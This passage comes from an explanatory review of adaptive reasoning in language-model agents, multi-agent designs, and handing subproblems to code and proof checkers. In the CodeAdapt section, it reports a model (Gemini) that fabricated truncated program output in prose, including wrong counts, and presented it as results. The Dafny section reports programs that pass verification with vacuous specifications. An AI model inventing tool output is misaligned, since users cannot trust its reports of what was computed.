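| 1 | A fixed sentence that says it has finished thinking |
| 2 | The current state and the available actions |
| 3 | The same, plus the goal and a reflection on recent actions |
| 4 | The same, plus an evaluation of each candidate action |

Training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4o completes tasks in simulated environments, and Yang and colleagues randomly assign a level to each of its actions. GPT-4o then writes a thought at that level that leads to the action it has already taken. The small model imitates these examples and learns to use all four levels about equally often.

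The second stage is reinforcement learning, which has to teach the model when to use each level. R1's training algorithm is poorly suited to this because it gives every step of a successful run the same credit. For each step of a successful run, CogRouter therefore generates a thought at all four levels while keeping the action fixed. It then measures how confidently the model predicts the action after each thought, using the average log probability of the action's tokens. Level k receives this share of the credit:

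gₖ = exp(2zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(2zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the confidence at level k, measured in standard deviations above or below the mean of the four levels. Suppose the model gives each token of the action a typical probability of 90% after a level 1 thought, 82% after level 2, 74% after level 3 and 67% after level 4. Level 1 then gets about 83% of the credit, level 2 gets 14%, and levels 3 and 4 share the rest. The extra thinking made the action less predictable, so training favours skipping that thinking in similar situations.

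This calculation has two weaknesses. First, it measures differences in standard deviations, so it ignores their absolute size. Typical probabilities of 99.9%, 99.8%, 99.7% and 99.6% would divide the credit in almost the same way, even though the choice of level would then make almost no difference. Second, each thought is written to fit an action already taken, so a high score shows only that the thought agrees with the action, not that it would have led the model to a better one. When Yang and colleagues test the trained agent, however, it has to choose its level and write its thought before it acts, so the test results don't depend on thoughts written to fit an action.

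They tested CogRouter on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a set of simple science experiments carried out through text commands. The table shows the average success rate on 200 tasks from each. All rows except the last use Qwen2.5-7B.

| System | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| First training stage only | 46.3% | 3,778 |
| R1's algorithm as the second stage | 68.3% | 4,367 |
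| AdaptThink, which turns thinking on or off at each step | 63.0% | 1,343 |
| CogRouter | 82.3% | 1,641 |
| OpenAI o3, prompted | 64.0% | 4,738 |

The comparison with o3 is weak evidence about switching, because CogRouter had trained on thousands of tasks from the same two collections, while o3 had only received instructions. R1's algorithm is a much fairer comparison, because it was applied to the same starting model and the same training tasks. CogRouter beat it by 14 points with 62% fewer tokens, and there were enough test tasks that this gap is unlikely to be luck. CogRouter took about 40% longer to train with this model, but on the household tasks it had already passed the final success rate of R1's algorithm by two-thirds of the way through training.

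The comparison with AdaptThink is less clear because AdaptThink differs from CogRouter in how it assigns credit as well as in its number of modes. AdaptThink gives a whole run a bonus for skipping thinking, wherever in the run this happens. Yang and colleagues conclude that two modes are too few, but they did not test a version of CogRouter with only levels 1 and 4, which would have separated the effect of the number of modes from that of the training method.

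The trained agents seem to vary their depth of thinking sensibly. In ScienceWorld, they used level 4 for 21.9% of first steps and for far fewer later ones, while level 1 rose from 48.5% of steps at the start to 94.8% at the end. They used level 4 more on long tasks than on short ones (22.4% against 7.6%). Agents trained with R1's algorithm drifted towards using level 4 at most steps, because deep thinking often appeared in successful runs and nothing penalised its length.

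In one run, the agent had to find a thermometer and measure the temperature of a substance. It made an overall plan at level 4, then moved between rooms and handled objects at level 1. When it found a door locked, it switched to level 3 to reflect on the obstacle and adjust its plan, then completed the task. Yang and colleagues chose this single case to illustrate the system, but it resembles what people do when something unexpected interrupts a routine. The agent got explicit feedback about the problem, though, so we can't tell from this run whether an agent at level 1 would notice a plan that was failing without such a clear signal.

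CogRouter takes its levels from ACT-R, John Anderson's theory of cognition, but the link is loose. The parts of the theory that Yang and colleagues match to their levels describe how a skill becomes automatic over weeks or months of practice, while CogRouter's agents choose a level afresh at each step. Training the model to copy an expert's choices worked less well than training it on random levels. When GPT-4o picked the level for each training example, the final agent used level 3 for 92.1% of its steps on household tasks and succeeded on 87.5% of the tasks, compared with 92.5% when the levels were random. As with R1-Zero, which was shaped by rewards, the model did better if it could find out for itself when each kind of thinking helped.

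*Ares* (2026) applies the same idea to models that already have effort settings. A small separate model reads the history of the task and picks the lowest setting that should be enough for the next step. It learns from examples labelled with the least effort each step needed.

### Separate planners, executors and critics

Some engineers go further and give planning, execution and revision to separate components. A planner writes the plan, an executor carries it out, and a critic looks for mistakes. Each is usually a language model with its own instructions and context.

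Developers' own ablations often support this division. *AblateCell* (2026) describes a system that reproduces and tests published models of biological cells. The system completed 88.9% of its tasks with a separate planner and executor, and 65.4% when one agent did both jobs, which also cost 55% more. *LoongFlow* (2025) reports that removing the planner from a system that packs circles into a space raised the average time to its best solution from 9.67 to 14.67 hours, over three runs. In *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist* (2026), a brain-imaging system recovered from only 31% of its errors on one data set after its developers merged all the roles into one agent.

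Such results show that a system depends on its parts. They don't show that the system is better than a well-designed single agent, because the developers wrote the instructions, tools and memory to suit the divided version. The division of labour may also not be the part that matters. *YouRA* (2026), a system for automated research, fell below its rivals on two of three models when its developers replaced its permanent record of hypotheses and evidence with short summaries. It also fell below its rivals when the developers removed the independent controller that decides when to move on.

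Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a fairer comparison by giving a single agent and four kinds of team the same tools, task prompts and total number of reasoning rounds. They tested up to nine models on six sets of tasks. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the single agent. On planning in the game Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the teams between 17.0% and 34.6%.

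The difference comes from whether parts of the work can be done at the same time. Financial analysts can look up news and company filings in parallel. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the grid and then crafts the wall, and each step depends on the one before. The team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, so two of the three worked on information that was already available. Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks.

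The four kinds of team mostly did worse than a single agent at coding. They did 2% to 15% worse on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes real faults in software projects, and between 19% worse and 2% better on command-line tasks. Each combination of model and design attempted only 20 tasks of each kind, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. The strongest models in the study (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) are now more than a year old, but if teams help less as single agents improve, newer coding agents should gain even less from being split up. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which is about building websites with teams of agents, also cites several studies in which the benefit of adding agents levelled off or reversed.

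These comparisons are not evidence against switching. The single agent on SWE-bench could read files, edit them, run tests and revise its edits in one continuous loop. It could therefore plan, execute and check its work, but without dividing those tasks between separate components.

### What a boundary costs

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why boundaries can be harmful. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that one component writes for the next. Because M is made from C, a standard result called the data processing inequality applies:

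I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so an ideal reader would always do at least as well with the full context.

Tran and Kiela note that real models, unlike ideal readers, overlook relevant facts in long or noisy contexts, and they predict that dividing the work could help in such cases. The effect of the filter in Chain of Mindset fits this prediction. The inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to reach an answer. The expression 637 × 829 fully determines its product, but a person who already has the three subtotals has much less left to calculate. A message that contains the result of a calculation can therefore be useful even though it adds no information in this technical sense.

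Tran and Kiela gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require linking several facts. One team had a planner, a series of workers and a component that combined their results. Others debated, took on roles such as sceptic, or answered independently. With 100 tokens, which is too few for real reasoning, the single agent averaged 29% and the debaters 37%. With 500, the single agent averaged 39% and the debaters 38%. At every budget above the smallest, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. Many earlier successes of teams may therefore have come from the extra tokens they used.

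### Critics that see nothing new

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) found that adding a critic to catch the executor's mistakes did not improve on plain ReAct for any of four models. The agents worked on planning problems such as stacking blocks and assigning hospital beds. A hidden formal model checked every action, and an impossible action ended the attempt. The best agent, GPT-4o with plain ReAct, solved 40% of the solvable problems. Adding the critic used 1.8 times as many tokens and barely reduced the number of impossible actions. It also made 15% of attempts run out of moves, compared with 0.6% for ReAct, because every rejected proposal counted as a move.

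This critic was the same model as the executor, read the same history and couldn't check the current state of the problem, so it had little chance of noticing anything the executor had missed. The executor could check the current state, but did so before only 7.3% of its actions, although its instructions advised it to check when unsure.

With 40 solvable problems per model, the study could detect only large benefits, and it deliberately used older models without reasoning training. The value of a critic also seems to depend on the model. In *InterveneBench* (2026), a test of how well models design studies of social policies, critics mattered more for Claude Sonnet models and DeepSeek-V3.2, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 gained more from having the task broken into parts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend having a reliable program test every action before it takes effect, rather than letting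 the model decide when to check. In their setting, this would turn each fatal mistake into an error message, though they don't know how often the agents would then recover.

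## How do models hand subproblems to code, solvers and proof checkers?

Besides rejecting impossible actions, a program can take over part of a model's reasoning, as the Python code in Chain of Mindset's algorithmic module did. The model translates a subproblem into a formal language, a program executes the translation exactly, and the model continues from the result. However, the program can't check whether the translation is right.

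Language models handed subproblems to code before reasoning models existed. In late 2022, two methods, program-aided language models and Program of Thoughts, had models write short Python programs for mathematical word problems instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. In 2023, Logic-LM extended this to logic by having the model write the premises in a formal notation and a solver draw the conclusion. If the solver returned an error message, the model used it to correct what it had written.

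### One puzzle, translated twice

*Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks* (Zhang, Colas and colleagues, 2025) includes a small puzzle that a Qwen3 model solved in this way. Three people stand in positions 1 to 3, from left to right. Each has a different hobby (gardening, climbing or singing), favourite film genre (drama, fantasy or comedy) and sport (baseball, cricket or water polo). The model turned five clues into conditions on positions.

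| Clue | Condition |
|---|---|
| The comedy fan's position is odd and the water polo player's even, or the reverse | comedy and water polo differ in parity |
| The climber is somewhere between the comedy fan and the singer | comedy < climbing < singing, or singing < climbing < comedy |
| The fantasy fan is not to the left of the comedy fan | fantasy ≥ comedy |
| The baseball player is not to the right of the fantasy fan | baseball ≤ fantasy |
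| The baseball player's position is odd and the fantasy fan's even, or the reverse | baseball and fantasy differ in parity |

Each set of three can be arranged in six ways, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible lines. The model's code tested them all, and only one meets every condition. The gardener comes first and likes comedy and baseball, the climber likes fantasy and water polo, and the singer likes drama and cricket.

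If the model had overlooked the "not" in the third clue and written fantasy ≤ comedy, the code would again find exactly one line, but the singer would come first and play baseball. A reader would see no sign of a problem in the output. Other mistranslations are easier to notice. With the first clue reversed, for example, three lines meet the conditions, and a puzzle like this should have only one solution.

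### Ordinary models with a Python interpreter

Zhang and colleagues built CodeAdapt, a system that lets a model mix text and Python for up to ten turns. After each turn, the model receives its code's printed output, any error messages, and its remaining time and token budget. They tested the system on four models without reasoning training and compared each with a related reasoning model. For example, they compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1.

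Because models often used code badly at first, the system also shows them two of their own solutions to similar problems. For each task, the model makes six attempts at each of five training problems. The system keeps the best three per problem and tries each as an example on the other four problems. This takes 90 runs (30 + 60), not counting retries. The system then keeps the two examples with the best average results, which favours methods that carry over to other problems. Choosing examples for all eight tasks cost less than $25 per model, while turning V3 into R1 cost about $300,000.

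The table shows average scores for the four pairs of models. All are percentages of correct answers except the score for the unrelated words, which measures how different the words are.

| Task | Step by step, no code | Code, no examples | CodeAdapt | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 35.2 | 41.1 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Writing text under constraints | 26.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
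| Tracking objects in a story | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Listing unrelated words | 76.1 | 73.8 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Correcting typos | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Countdown with the numbers 1 to 10 | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
| Logic grids like the one above | 51.2 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Three of the four models beat their reasoning counterparts overall, and all four used 10% to 81% fewer tokens. V3 scored 67.2%, compared with 54.7% for R1. More than half of the 918 problems come from the first two tasks, where CodeAdapt did well, so V3's lead shrinks from 12.5 points to about 8 if every task counts equally. The reasoning models did far better on competition mathematics.

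The comparison also favours CodeAdapt because the reasoning models saw no examples, but examples explain only part of the gain. With every task counted equally, V3 averaged 44.7% without code or examples, 50.1% with examples alone and 70.1% with both. Zhang and colleagues didn't give the reasoning models code, so the results don't show whether code can replace reasoning training or would add to it.

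### Switching by need or by habit?

Zhang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4.1 to estimate how much of the reasoning was in code, based on 25 traces per task from one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The share was about 80% for logic grids, 20% for competition mathematics and 10% for listing unrelated words. They conclude that CodeAdapt adapts its strategy to each problem.

But these are averages for whole tasks, and they could come from a model that judges each problem separately or from one that has just learned to use code for logic grids. The second is plausible because the system picks its two examples separately for each task, and those examples show the model how much code to use.

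The scores also suggest that habit plays a large part. Adding examples raised the Countdown score by 58 points. All the Countdown problems use the same ten numbers and differ only in the target, so a program that solves one needs little change to solve the next. On AIME, where the problems vary a lot, the gain was less than one point.

Such a habit can be useful, and children in Siegler's studies also came to prefer strategies that had worked before. The habit would be less useful on an unusual problem of a familiar type. To test whether a model switches according to what a problem needs, researchers could mix examples from different tasks, or check whether the model uses more code on the logic grids it can't solve otherwise.

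A model can switch ways of reasoning within a single trace in response to the problem. V3 had to write a paragraph whose four sentences ended in "walk", "tumbling", "another" and "lunatic". When its code showed that the second sentence ended in "trees", V3 rewrote that sentence.

In a less encouraging trace, Gemini was asked to find the smallest base with more than ten "beautiful" numbers. A number is beautiful in base b if it has two digits in that base and they add up to its square root. For example, 81 is written 63 in base 13, and 6 + 3 = 9. Gemini wrote a correct program, but the system cut off the output after base 101. Gemini then wrote the missing lines of output itself, up to base 999, which took more than 12,000 tokens. For base 331 it wrote 7, when the correct count is 15.

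None of the invented counts was above ten, so Gemini flagged its code as possibly wrong. It ran essentially the same search again, printed only the answer, and got 211, which is correct. The original code had been right, although Zhang and colleagues describe this as a model finding a fault in its code. The error came from Gemini writing the counts in text when that step needed a program.

The problem can also be solved without a search, so whether a subproblem needs code can depend on what the solver notices first. If the digits are a and c and their sum is s, then s² = ab + c, so s(s − 1) = a(b − 1) and b − 1 divides s(s − 1). Since s and s − 1 have no common factor, each prime power in b − 1 divides one or the other. If b − 1 has k different prime factors, that gives 2ᵏ possibilities for s, but s = 1 doesn't count because a would be 0. Getting more than ten beautiful numbers therefore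 requires at least four different primes. The smallest product of four is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, so the smallest b is 211.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Running a program usually settles a limited number of cases. To establish a general theorem, a model can write a proof for a proof checker. The most popular proof checker among mathematicians is Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language for precise definitions, statements and proofs. Lean comes with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that it has already checked.

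The model can find a proof by any method, because Lean checks every step of the result using a small program called the kernel. Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through, but de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that people can export a proof and check it independently.

In September 2026, Claude completed the first full computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the model worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. To trust the proof, a reader has to run the checker and confirm that the final statement is Fermat's Last Theorem, but does not have to read every line.

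The statement can go wrong even when it is only one line long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives this attempt at Fermat's theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Suppose a model translates Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ." This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the model wrote that for every n there are *some* positive numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ, Lean would accept a trivial proof, since setting a, b and c to 1 gives 1 + 1 ≠ 1.

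When OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, about 45% came with code for the proof checker Lean. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, none of which had Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it covered every main result. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result.

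For the others, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had confirmed the two matched. In November, Xena wrote that many of the papers still lacked this check, though it had no reason to expect failures.

Comparing statements can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena thinks the proof's success is the best evidence that these definitions are right. If one of them described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the proof could still succeed if a definition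 were too loose, because adding groups to the list makes the theorem easier to prove. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalizing all of mathematics but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### Proofs about software

Models can also prove things about programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover particular test programs, inputs under 64 MB and a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. The proofs rule out crashes and memory errors, but they don't establish that a library works correctly,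 so an image library that turned every photograph into a black square could still pass.

To prove that a program is correct, someone has to write down what it should do. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Dafny, a language in which programmers can state conditions that a program's result must meet. In one example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the condition only requires the result not to be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 then passes the checker.

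Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier method for writing verified code. On one set of simple tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those stated no condition that the result had to meet, so the checker confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish. The worked example in the prompt had no such condition either, so the model may have copied the omission, just as CodeAdapt's models seem to have copied how much code to use.

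In their own system, every proof has to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 14.8% on another. Some of these failures may come from faults in the tests or in the conversion from Dafny to another language, rather than from a wrong specification. The specifications were also tested directly, including on whether they accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Of 1,316 programs that had passed both the checker and the hidden tests, only 40.7% had specifications that passed this test. Many of the other programs were apparently right even though their specifications were too weak or otherwise faulty. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck is now writing the specification, not the proof. They work for a company that sells verification, but these results support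 their claim.

### People and programs make different slips

People also become more exact when they switch from ordinary thought to a procedure, but they sometimes give the procedure the wrong problem. Students who mistakenly wrote 6S = P for six students per professor could usually do the algebra that followed. Similarly, the Python code would have tested all 216 lines correctly even if the model had misread a clue.

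People and programs differ more in execution. Someone who multiplies 637 by 829 in her head may lose a subtotal, while a program gets the same product every time. A program with a bug will repeat its mistake on every problem, much like a pupil who borrows in subtraction without reducing the digit she borrowed from. But a pupil who gets stuck may improvise an answer, while a program that can't continue usually stops with an error message, which gives the model a chance to correct the code.

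A wrong translation that still runs produces no error message. People and models can both catch some of these mistakes by trying a case whose answer they already know. For example, substituting 60 students and 10 professors into 6S = P gives 360 = 10, which is false. Similarly, for the list 5, 3, 7, a good specification should accept 7 and reject 0.
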